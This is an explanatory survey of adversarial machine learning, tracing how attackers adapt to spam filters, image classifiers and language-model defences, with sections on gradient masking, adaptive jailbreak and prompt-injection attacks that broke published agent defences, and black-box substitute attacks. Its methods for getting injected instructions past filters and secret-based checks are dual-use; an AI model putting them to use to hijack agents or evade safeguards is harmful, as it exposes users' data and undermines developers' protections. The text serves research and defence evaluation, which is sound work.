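# Attackers and defenders of machine-learning systems: how each adapts to the other, and whether defence can keep pace

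## What the contest is, and what keeping pace could mean

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. The targets include spam filters, malware detectors, face-recognition systems and the large language models behind chatbots. Conventional software usually fails because a programmer made a mistake, but a learned model can fail even when its code is correct. It relies on statistical patterns learned from examples, and an attacker can construct an input for which those patterns produce the wrong answer. Attackers search for such inputs, or for ways to corrupt the training itself. Defenders build and run the systems, and try to stop the attacks or limit the harm they do. Each side sees some of what the other does and adapts to it.

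The simplest case is a linear spam filter. It holds a list of words with a number, or weight, for each, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose that "free" scores +2.0, "winner" scores +1.5 and the threshold is 2.5. A message with both words scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it. The sender now adds two ordinary words that turn up mostly in legitimate mail and score −0.8 each. The total falls to 1.9 and the message passes, with its sales pitch intact. (One added word would have left it at 2.7, still blocked.)

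Real spammers worked this way. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, describes senders who misspelled "bad" words and padded their messages with "good" ones guessed from a reference vocabulary. Researchers refined the method by changing the words with the largest weights first, which kept the edits few and the message readable. They also proposed training the filter to weight words more evenly, so that the sender has to change more of them. If retraining shrinks the weights of ordinary words in the example to −0.3 each, the sender can still beat the filter but needs four of those words instead of two.

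### The kinds of attack

The sender used evasion, which means altering an input so that a finished model misjudges it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Poisoning corrupts the training data or the model itself while the model is still learning. For example, a spammer might flood a filter that learns from incoming mail with harmless messages containing "winner", until the filter no longer treats the word as a sign of spam. Some poisoning aims to ruin a model for everybody. A backdoor attack is narrower and trains the model to respond to a particular trigger but otherwise behave normally. A road-sign classifier with a backdoor might read every stop sign correctly except those bearing a certain sticker. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes backdoors as the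 only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the later inputs.

Attackers can alter some inputs much more freely than others. Someone attacking an image classifier can change any pixel slightly, but altered malware must still work, as Li, Li and colleagues (2021) stress in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*. For example, an Android app must declare the permissions it uses. If an attacker deletes a suspicious-looking declaration to get past the detector, the app throws an error when it runs.

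Language models added two kinds of attack, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes by whose intentions the attack defeats. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's developer, typically to extract harmful material that the safeguards should withhold. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user by planting instructions in a web page, an email or a document. The user's assistant reads the instructions and follows them, perhaps sending private data to a stranger or deleting files. NIST uses the term more broadly to include injections that users type in themselves, and calls the planted kind "indirect".

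Although the contest is now associated with neural networks, Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed closely by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits to an email could fool linear spam filters. Poisoning attacks on worm detection and spam classification followed in 2006 and 2008. Malware defenders had relied on signatures, patterns that analysts extract by hand from known samples, but attackers could evade these by encrypting or repacking their code. There also came to be too many samples to handle this way. Kaspersky, a security firm, detected 33.4 million unique malicious files in 2020. Learned detectors were meant to catch new samples automatically, but adversarial examples fooled them too. In 2013 and 2014 two groups independently found that they could fool neural networks by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change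 to the input moves the output most. Biggio's group wanted to evade security software, while Szegedy's wanted to understand what image networks had learned and was surprised to find that changes almost invisible to a person were enough to fool them. Algorithms that need little computation proved far better than people at attacking image classifiers. With language models, people have often done better, and Nasr and colleagues describe experts who find jailbreaks by trial and error where automated methods have failed.

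### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A claim that a system is robust means little unless it specifies the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask every defender for a threat model that states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. One can also add a budget. In the spam filter example, whether the filter holds depends on the threat model. Suppose no word scores below −0.8. The original filter then still catches the example message if the sender may only add one word, but fails if the sender may add two. A sender who may misspell "free" gets through with a single change, because the score drops to 1.5.

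For images, researchers usually write the limit as a distance. If x is the original input and x′ the altered one, the attacker may submit any x′ for which D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D might be the largest change to any single pixel. The defender then wants a low value of

E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum taken over all x′ such that D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here f is the model, y the correct answer and L the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. The maximum is the loss on the worst input within the limit, and E averages it over ordinary inputs. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate an average, but finding the true maximum requires the best possible attack. Testers usually can't compute that attack, so they use the best one they have. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look better than it is.

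The small-change limit is a convention. Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real threats poorly, but defend it as a well-defined place to start, because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. Biggio and Roli are more critical, arguing that an attacker who wants to get past a detector has no reason to keep the change minimal and will use all the freedom available to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

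Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker can read its internals, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between; they might know the type of model but not its trained weights. Even a black-box attacker usually knows something about the target. Anyone attacking a spam filter, for example, knows what it is for and roughly what mail it learned from, and can open an account and send test messages to it. A defence that withstands every white-box attack within its limits also withstands the black-box ones, but a defence that withstands black-box attacks may still fail against white-box ones.

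Repeated tries also make the usual measure, the attack success rate, ambiguous. It can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets against which at least one attempt succeeds. If one variant in a hundred gets past a filter, the rate per attempt is 1 per cent, but a sender with unlimited tries may get every message through.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the order of moves

The standard principle in security, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883, is that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows its whole design. Only the key, a small secret that users can change, should need protecting. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning by requiring that anything a defender keeps secret be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible for an attacker to work out by querying the system. New random numbers drawn for each input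 meet both conditions. A fixed random quantity added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The spam filter's weights meet neither condition well, because an attacker can work them out by sending test messages, and a retrained filter will give much the same weights to the same words.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) grants that hiding a well-built design can make it harder to attack, since attackers must first find out how it works. For malware detection, Li and colleagues go further and advise defenders to keep secret the set of file features that the detector examines, for example by randomising it, because an attacker who practises on a stand-in model needs to know that set. But depending on secrecy is dangerous. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable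 Objectives* (2025) objects that once the secret is out, the robustness of the entire system is at risk.

The principle rests on the order of moves. The defender commits to a design and deploys it, then the attacker studies it, directly or by probing, and chooses an attack to suit. An attack designed or tuned against a particular defence is an adaptive attack. Many evaluations instead use a fixed set of attacks collected before the defence existed. Such a static evaluation measures the defence only against attackers who have not adapted to it.

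A case from Biggio and Roli shows the difference. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025 per cent of the malicious files, and they guessed that the model's nonlinearity protected it. But the strategy suited linear models, so its low success rate was due to the choice of attack. Biggio's group wrote a gradient-based attack for nonlinear models, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

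The two sides also face different burdens of proof. An attacker needs only one input that works. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no such input exists. The long record of broken defences suggests that defenders often fail to show this.

### Reactive and proactive arms races

Defenders also get further moves, and Biggio and Roli distinguish two ways of using them. The first is a reactive arms race, in which the attacker analyses the current defence and devises a way round it, the defender analyses the new attack and devises a countermeasure, and the cycle repeats. For example, around 2005 spammers began to put their text inside attached pictures, where word-based filters could not read it. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random visual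 noise, much like the distorted lettering that websites used to keep spam bots out, and defenders turned to classifiers trained on low-level visual features. Image spam has since declined, though spammers kept finding other tricks.

In a proactive arms race, the defender plays both attacker and defender before release, identifying likely threats, simulating attacks, building countermeasures where they seem necessary, and repeating the process. Unlike a purely reactive defence, this can stop an attack that nobody has yet used, but it depends on the defender's imagination. Its proponents make modest claims for it. *Wild Patterns* presents it as a way to anticipate attackers, and *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) says that it typically delays each step of the reactive race because attackers need more time, skill and resources to find a weakness.

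*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes two schools of thought among researchers, one working on preventing attacks and the other on fixing a system after an attack. According to a footnote in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a defender who only reacts can compete with a proactive one in certain abstract models by using a learning method that minimises regret. Regret is the gap between the defender's actual losses and those under the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight.

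### Three standards for keeping pace

Whether defence can keep pace depends on the standard it has to meet. The strictest standard is that no successful attack exists within the threat model, which ordinary testing cannot establish. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure. A determined attacker's failure to break the system is better evidence, and a proof is better still. Cryptographers often have proofs that hold under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues find no comparable security proofs for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and describe most protections as empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they seem to work.

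A second standard allows successful attacks as long as they cost more than they yield. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and brings in v when it does, the attack pays only when p × v exceeds c. By this standard, a partial defence can be worth having. Suppose a defence stretches an attack from one second to ten. A spammer who needs a million separate adversarial examples then faces about 116 days of computing instead of 12, and may give up, though the delay won't deter a spy who wants a single file. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that such a defence has not increased robustness, which is right under the no-attack standard. An attack's cost can also fall after a defence is released, once attackers share their methods. Biggio and Roli point to phishing kits, which let unskilled people run attacks that skilled ones devised. The cost on the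 day of release is therefore poor evidence of durable robustness, which is protection that still holds after attackers have learned how the defence works and had time to adapt.

The remaining standard is speed of repair. Some attacks will succeed and some will be profitable, and the defender aims to find and close them before they do much harm. This depends less on the model and more on the people running it, who have to notice the attack, understand it and change the system. Whether fast repair is enough also depends on the kind of damage. A spam message that arrives before the filter's next update wastes a few seconds of its reader's time, but if a prompt injection has sent a company's files to an outsider, an update the next morning will not recover them.

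## How attackers adapt to a published defence

Researchers who publish a defence usually describe its design in full, and many release the code. An attacker can then follow a fairly standard routine. They read how the defence works, find the assumption it rests on, and write an objective that includes beating the defence. They then search for an input that meets the objective and check that it really works. If an attempt fails, they use what they learned from it to start again.

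Suppose senders get past the spam filter that adds up word weights by padding their messages with ordinary words. The filter's owner notices and adds a second check, which blocks any message ending in a run of unrelated words. This check catches only senders who pad. A sender who learns of it can misspell "free" instead, which lowers the score below the threshold without adding any words for the second check to detect.

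*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audits jailbreak defences by testing the assumptions they rely on. For each defence, the auditors list what must be true for it to work and derive the failure they would expect to see if each assumption were false. They use prompts already in public circulation, reasoning that if these are enough to violate a defence's assumptions, no tailored attack is needed to refute the defence.

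For a neural network, the attacker can write the objective as a formula. Suppose a defender adds a detector that tries to tell adversarial images from natural ones. The attacker now has two models to fool and can look for an altered input x′ that minimises

J(x′) = A(x′) + λ B(x′).

A is low when the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants, B is low when the detector classifies the image as natural, and λ sets the balance between them. An attack that minimises A alone doesn't take the detector into account, so it evades detection only by chance.

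Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Many failed even when the attacker did not know a detector was in use. When Carlini and Wagner tailored the attack's objective to each detector, they broke all ten, both with and without access to the models' internals. The designers had relied on properties that seemed to distinguish adversarial images from natural ones but were specific to the attacks they had tried.

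Combining defences also gave little more protection than using them individually. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested three combinations, including one made of detectors that other researchers had recently proposed. Attacks written for the combinations defeated all three with small changes to the image.

### Gradient masking

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient. They compute how a small change in each pixel would change the loss, move every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat, often hundreds of times. Gradient masking, in which a defence hides or flattens the gradient, stops this search without making the model any harder to fool.

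Rounding is a simple way to hide the gradient that a standard attack follows. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees the image. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 0.5. If the attacker tries 0.53, that also becomes 0.5, so the classifier's output doesn't change. The measured gradient is zero, and the standard attack has no direction to move in. Yet a brightness of 0.56 would round to 0.6, which might be enough to change the classifier's answer.

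The defended system computes f(g(x)), where g is the rounding and f is the original classifier. By the chain rule, its slope is f′(g(x)) × g′(x). Rounding is flat between its jumps, so g′(x) is zero there, and so is the product. But g(x) is always close to x, and a function that returns x has a slope of 1, so the attacker replaces g′(x) with 1 and uses f′(g(x)) as the slope. If this slope is positive at 0.5, brightening the pixel should raise the loss. The attacker brightens it in steps of 0.01, running the real rounding each time, and sees no effect until the value passes 0.55 and the rounded input jumps. The same calculation gives a direction for every pixel of a full image at once.

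Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced this method as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). The attacker uses the substitute only to choose the direction in which to change the input, and still runs the real defence to compute the output. When they used the substitute for both, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

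The attacker can also use a substitute other than a function that returns its input. A defence called thermometer encoding turned each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale became 1111110000. Its designers hoped to disrupt the nearly linear behaviour that they blamed for adversarial examples. They wrote an attack for the encoded images, and the classifier still got 50 per cent of images right when each pixel could change by up to 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced each hard step in the encoding with a ramp when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to zero under the same limit.

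Other defences masked the gradient with randomness. One resized each image at random and added a random border, so a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next. Its designers ruled out an attack over many more draws as "computationally impossible", and their strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8 per cent. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws and reduced accuracy to zero. A third group of defences put the image through so many computations in sequence that the gradient became tiny or enormous. PixelDefend, which used a second network to clean the image first, claimed 46 per cent accuracy on a standard set of small photographs. An attack that used a substitute for the cleaning step reduced that to 9 per cent.

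Athalye, Carlini and Wagner took their targets from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined nine accepted papers that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without offering a proof, although one of the nine proposed a detection method and did not present it as a defence. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for masking that follows from the design of the defence. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, in every case within the threat model that the designers had set. The partial break was of Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one that a generating network can produce; the attack succeeded on 45 per cent of images. The remaining two defences used adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks, and their claims survived. (Thermometer encoding made adversarial training worse. The designers reported 80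 per cent accuracy for the combination, which the new attack cut to 30, while adversarial training alone kept about 50.)

The designers could have noticed that something was wrong. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if black-box attacks work better, the white-box attack must be failing for a reason other than the model's strength. Thermometer encoding showed this pattern: attacks copied from another model left the combined defence with 67 per cent accuracy, while the designers' white-box attack left it with 80. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists four further signs: one-step attacks beat many-step attacks, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, a larger permitted change does not raise the success rate, and an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images. Researchers then began to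 treat a defence that showed none of the five signs as free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs do not cover every case, so a defence that shows none of them may still be masking its gradients.

By 2020 many designers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks of their own. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen of the defences they examined, which were recent work from three leading conferences. The designers had tried to evaluate these defences adaptively, but their attacks were incomplete. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each must be tuned by hand to a particular defence. A designer's own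 test is therefore hard to interpret, because a designer who missed an attack while building the defence may miss it again while testing.

### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers began defending language models, they often went back to testing against fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve of the resulting defences with adaptive attacks. The reported attack success rate for most of the twelve had been near zero. The adaptive attacks wholly or substantially broke all twelve, with success rates above 90 per cent against most of them.

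The attacks share a loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to success, selects the promising ones, updates the method of proposing, and goes round again. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop with four kinds of search:

- **Gradient search** adapts the method used on images. It works poorly because text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words) that nobody can change by a small amount. One well-known version needs 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of only 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues used it against one defence.
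- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to write attacks. The attacking model received the methods section of the paper describing the defence, made five attempts per session with feedback after each, and had its weights adjusted after repeated sessions.
- **Evolutionary search** keeps a pool of candidates and asks a language model to rewrite the better ones. A second model scores each result from 1 to 10, because a bare "failed" would give the search nothing to improve on.
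- **Human attackers** competed online for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part in 40 challenges, submitting texts and watching the target's reasoning and actions. The organisers did not tell them which defences were in use.

Three of the defences rely on prompting. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special symbols, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a protective text found by optimisation. The first two are designed for injections that distract the model from the user's task. The search defeated Prompt Sandwiching by presenting the attacker's task as a prerequisite for the user's task, so repeating the user's request did not help. Against RPO, which is designed to stop jailbreaks, reinforcement learning succeeded on 98 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests and gradient search on 96 per cent.

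Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers, also aimed at jailbreaks, failed on every harmful request, and StruQ failed in every case tested. Attackers' success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from the 2 per cent its designers had reported to 96 per cent under evolutionary search. Many of the successful texts posed as messages from the system. The designers had mostly prepared their training attacks in advance, and Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training on images likewise fails unless it keeps generating new attacks against the current model.

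Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that each place a separate detector beside the main model. The attack texts that got past them tended to look like routine office notices. A filter strict enough to block those texts would also block a lot of ordinary mail.

The last two defences depend on a secret. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a hidden key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model does not repeat the key, the text has presumably hijacked it. The attack redefined the task so that the assigned work became a step towards the attacker's task, which the system then did about as accurately as an undefended one. MELON runs an agent (a language model that can act through tools such as email) twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a hidden request for a summary. If both runs produce the same action,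 the action must have come from the untrusted text. An attacker who knows this can write an injection that applies only when the model is not summarising. With Llama-3.3 70B as the agent, evolutionary search succeeded on 76 per cent of scenarios when the attacker did not know how MELON worked and 95 per cent when the attacker had full knowledge of it, so keeping the design secret helped only a little.

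The table gives results from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for agents. Each success rate is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded. The fixed attack uses one standard template. The adaptive search could make up to 800 queries per scenario and counts as successful if any of them worked. The agent is Gemini 2.5 Pro except in the GPT-5 Mini column and for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

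| Defence | Class | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | – | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
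| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | Secret | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack failed against GPT-5 Mini in every scenario, even with no defence, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75 per cent of them. A test using only the fixed attack would have made the undefended model look completely safe. PIGuard did best of the filters, but it cut the share of ordinary user tasks that Gemini completed from 74 to 39 per cent.

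As a group, people did better than the automated search. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69 per cent. This comparison favours the humans because it sets the combined results of up to several hundred people against a single run of the search. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75 per cent, and the search did better than the other two. Nasr and colleagues suspect that several independent runs would have improved the search's results considerably.

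### Budgets and the choice of targets

Each of these studies refutes a specific claim by finding inputs that beat a defence under the conditions in which its designers said it held. How well the results predict whether the next defence will fail depends partly on how the attackers chose their targets. The 2018 study is strong on this point because it took every paper from one conference that met its criteria. Nasr and colleagues selected well-known defences and matched each with the attack they thought most likely to work. They also left out designs in which an agent settles on its plan before it reads any untrusted material, because their attack was bound to fail against those in most of the chosen scenarios. Their success against all twelve defences they tested is therefore not evidence against such designs.

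Nicholas Carlini is also an author of all five studies, from the two 2017 papers to *The Attacker Moves Second*, so it helps that other researchers have found the same thing. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight agent defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50 per cent.

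An attacker's budget matters more for some kinds of test than for others. Two of the three common reasons Carlini and colleagues give for testing a model are to stop someone who will actually attack it and to measure how it behaves in the worst case. For the worst-case measurement, it makes sense to assume an attacker with unlimited resources. Nasr and colleagues say they did not try to measure how hard each defence is to break, and they would count a defence as broken if a cluster of processors could break it in a day. That is a reasonable standard for a claim of robustness, but a company deciding whether to install a filter also needs to know how many attackers would make that effort.

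When evolutionary search succeeded, it needed few queries for an automated attacker. The median was 14 against Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the highest median for any defended model was 110, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini. However, the search against filters received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, while many real attackers see only whether a request was blocked or answered.

In one scenario of the human competition, MELON cut the success rate per attempt against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1 per cent to 0.4 per cent, so an attacker would need about 250 tries on average instead of 9. The defence still failed by the per-target measure, but it would have hindered an attacker who had to pay for each attempt or risked discovery. The effect depended heavily on the model. With GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the rate was 1.9 per cent without MELON and 2.4 per cent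 with it.

Nasr and colleagues consider filters limited but still useful, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The fixed attack, for example, had a 0 per cent success rate against PIGuard.

### Why language-model defences are harder to test

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on attacking and defending language models is in a worse state than earlier work on images, because the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. For images, researchers can specify exactly what the attacker may do (change each pixel by at most 8/255, for example) and what counts as success (the wrong label). A language model should never produce harmful output, whatever the input, so someone attempting a jailbreak may write anything, and may even retrain the model if its weights are available. Success is also hard to define.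 A model that repeats a harmful passage on request has produced harmful text, but has given the attacker no new information.

Attacks on language models are also harder to search for. An attack on an image model can increase the model's loss directly, but no formula measures how harmful a language model's reply is. Researchers use proxies instead, such as the probability that the reply begins with an agreeable phrase, and even those are hard to optimise over text. When a good gradient attack fails against an image model, and the tester has ruled out gradient masking, the failure is evidence that the model is robust. A failed automated attack on a language model is much weaker evidence, because people regularly find attacks that the algorithms miss.

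*RAISED* (2026) proposes a defence for agents. Its developers ran a published adaptive attack against their models, and for most configurations the attacking system's reward stayed at exactly zero. Near misses scored the same as hopeless attempts, so the system had nothing to learn from. This resembles gradient masking in a new setting, because the search stalls for lack of a signal and its failure does not show that the model is strong. The developers recognised this and claimed robustness only against static attacks.

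Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and Rando and colleagues list several ways this goes wrong. Many judges exaggerate the attacker's success by counting any reply other than a refusal, even a useless one. A defence built around a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly because the judge overlooks the same failures as the filter. Attacks can also fool the judge. Nasr and colleagues saw an attacking model raise its score against StruQ by repeating a phrase many times. This exploited a habit of language models and revealed nothing about the defence, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

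Prompt injection is easier to score in some respects, because a program can check whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file. Testers still have to decide what counts as a successful attack. For example, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an attack as successful against a defence with an alarm only if the agent acts before the first alarm.

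A defence can also appear effective by making the model useless, since a model that refuses everything is safe. Researchers can measure an image classifier's usefulness by its accuracy on a test set, but they have no agreed measure for a model that people use for thousands of tasks. And companies update their models without notice, so a later researcher may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

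### Learning from one attempt to the next

An adaptive search with 800 tries might outperform a fixed attack with one mainly because of the extra tries rather than learning. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the two. One language model attacked another for up to 15 rounds in 21 invented scenarios, such as persuading an assistant to reveal a password or to approve a paper based on forged review scores. The attacker kept a record of its attempts and the replies, while the defender started afresh each round, as a chatbot does when a user opens a new conversation. Three of the scenarios were also run with an attacker that had the same 15 attempts but no record of earlier ones. The attacker with the record won 13 of 36 contests, and the one without it won none.

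In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, for a total of 945 contests. After one round, attackers had won 0 per cent of contests against Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1 per cent against Gemini. After 15 rounds, they had won 7.9, 9.5 and 16.8 per cent, and these rates were still rising. The increase is partly due to the design, because Jain and colleagues had revised their scenarios to favour ones where attacks could succeed over several rounds. Most pairings also had only five contests per scenario.

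They then saved the input sequences from 62 successful contests and replayed them. The sequences worked again in 67 per cent of trials on the model they came from, but in only 12 per cent on other models. This helps to explain why static tests make defences look stronger than they are. Attacks collected on one model mostly exploit that model's particular weaknesses, so a different model may resist most of them and still have weaknesses of its own. In a larger follow-up, for example, Claude leaked the password in 30 of 60 contests but never accepted the forged review scores, while Gemini leaked the password in 3 of 60 and accepted the scores in 26.

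Jain and colleagues added one paragraph telling the defender to trust its original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, this cut the learning attacker's success rate from 41 to 26 per cent. The forged review scores stopped working, but the password leaked as often as before.

Other tests from 2026 also found a gap between static and adaptive attacks, though its size varied. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best static attack on each of several defences with the best adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7 per cent for the static attacks and 41.8 per cent for the adaptive ones. On a second model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues found much larger increases, which suggests that the result depends a good deal on the attack,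 the model and the budget.

In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) broke a defence they had built for systems that look up documents before answering a question. Attackers can plant false documents for these systems to find. The defence's first layer screens documents as they arrive, the second ranks them by how far the system should trust them, and the third compares the answers of three language models from different companies. The standard attack, which copies the target question word for word into the planted documents, succeeded 79 per cent of the time without the defence and 1 per cent with it. The researchers then stopped copying the question word for word and gave the documents plausible titles. All 500 test documents passed the first layer, and the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time with the full defence and 56 per cent without it. The later layers failed because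 both relied on the same poisoned documents, and the three models could agree almost perfectly on a false answer.

The disguise weakened the attack, which in its original form had succeeded 79 per cent of the time against an undefended system. Compared with that figure, the three layers of defence lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points, whereas the static test had indicated a drop of 78.

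Some protections have survived adaptive attack so far. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a language-model attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine set-ups, revising its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but ordinary program code that checked each response before the user received it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), a proved limit on what untrusted text could authorise held against every kind of attack the researchers tried, although only 12 attempts tested whether an attacker could get an action authorised. The same system's unproved defence, which had stopped 94 per cent of static attacks, weakened modestly under adaptive attack.

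## How attackers work against a defence they cannot see

Most companies that run a classifier or a chatbot keep its weights private, and many say little about the safeguards around it. An attacker who cannot read the defence can still send it inputs and see what comes back. Keeping a design secret may therefore help only a little, as Nasr and colleagues found with MELON. The two main ways round secrecy are to train a copy of the hidden model and practise on that, and to search for a working input by querying the real system.

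### Practising on a substitute

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another model trained for the same task, even when the two have different designs. Researchers call this transfer. An attacker can train a substitute model, use its gradients to craft an attack, and send only the finished input to the hidden target.

Training a substitute takes labelled data, which the attacker may not have. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, got the labels from the target itself. For a system that reads handwritten digits, the attacker starts with about ten images of each digit, asks the target to label them, and trains a first substitute on the answers. The attacker then makes a new image from each old one, using

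x_new = x + λ · sgn(∂F_c/∂x).

Here F_c is the substitute's output for the label c that the target gave the image x. The sign function turns each pixel's slope into +1 or −1, and λ sets the size of the step (0.1 in the main tests). The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so their labels help show where the target's boundaries lie. The attacker has the target label them, retrains the substitute and repeats. Substitutes trained on images of random noise failed to learn.

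Papernot and colleagues tested this on MetaMind, an online service that trained a network on their 50,000 digits without revealing its design. They started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and doubled the set six times, to 6,400 images. The resulting substitute identified 67 per cent of test digits correctly, compared with about 95 per cent for the target, but 78.72 per cent of the adversarial examples made on it fooled the target. That figure rose to 84.24 per cent with a substitute that started from 150 standard test images. These attacks changed the images a good deal, by up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, though people could still read the digits.

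Doubling the set each round soon requires too many queries, so in later rounds the attacker can instead extend only a random sample of the images. An attacker who starts with 100 images, doubles the set three times and then adds 100 images in each of three more rounds needs 1,100 labels, whereas six doublings would need 6,400. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that attacks using this method achieved misclassification rates of 96.19 per cent for a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94 per cent for one hosted by Google, after only 800 queries.

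A defence that masks the target's gradients does little against this method, because the attacker uses the substitute's gradients. Training the target on adversarial examples made for several other models works better. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) reports that this defence withstood nearly every attack in a public competition in 2017. It also notes that nobody had yet shown that a substitute trained on synthetic images could be used to fool models that classify varied natural photographs. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that transfer still weakens when the substitute has a different architecture from the target or learned from different data. The replayed attacks of Jain and colleagues showed the same for language models.

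### Searching with yes-or-no answers

An attacker without a good substitute can search for a decision boundary using only the target's decisions. Suppose a filter refuses one picture and accepts another. The attacker blends the two in equal parts and submits the result. If the filter refuses the blend, a boundary lies between the blend and the accepted picture; if it accepts the blend, a boundary lies between the blend and the refused picture. Either answer halves the interval to search, and the attacker can repeat the process on the remaining half. After n queries the interval is 1/2ⁿ of its original length, so 20 queries locate the boundary to about one millionth of the starting distance.

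This finds the boundary along only one line. The picture at that point may be accepted but look nothing like the one the attacker wants to get through. A colour image 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers, so it can be changed in many other directions, and the boundary may be much closer in one of them. The attacker uses most of their queries to find that direction.

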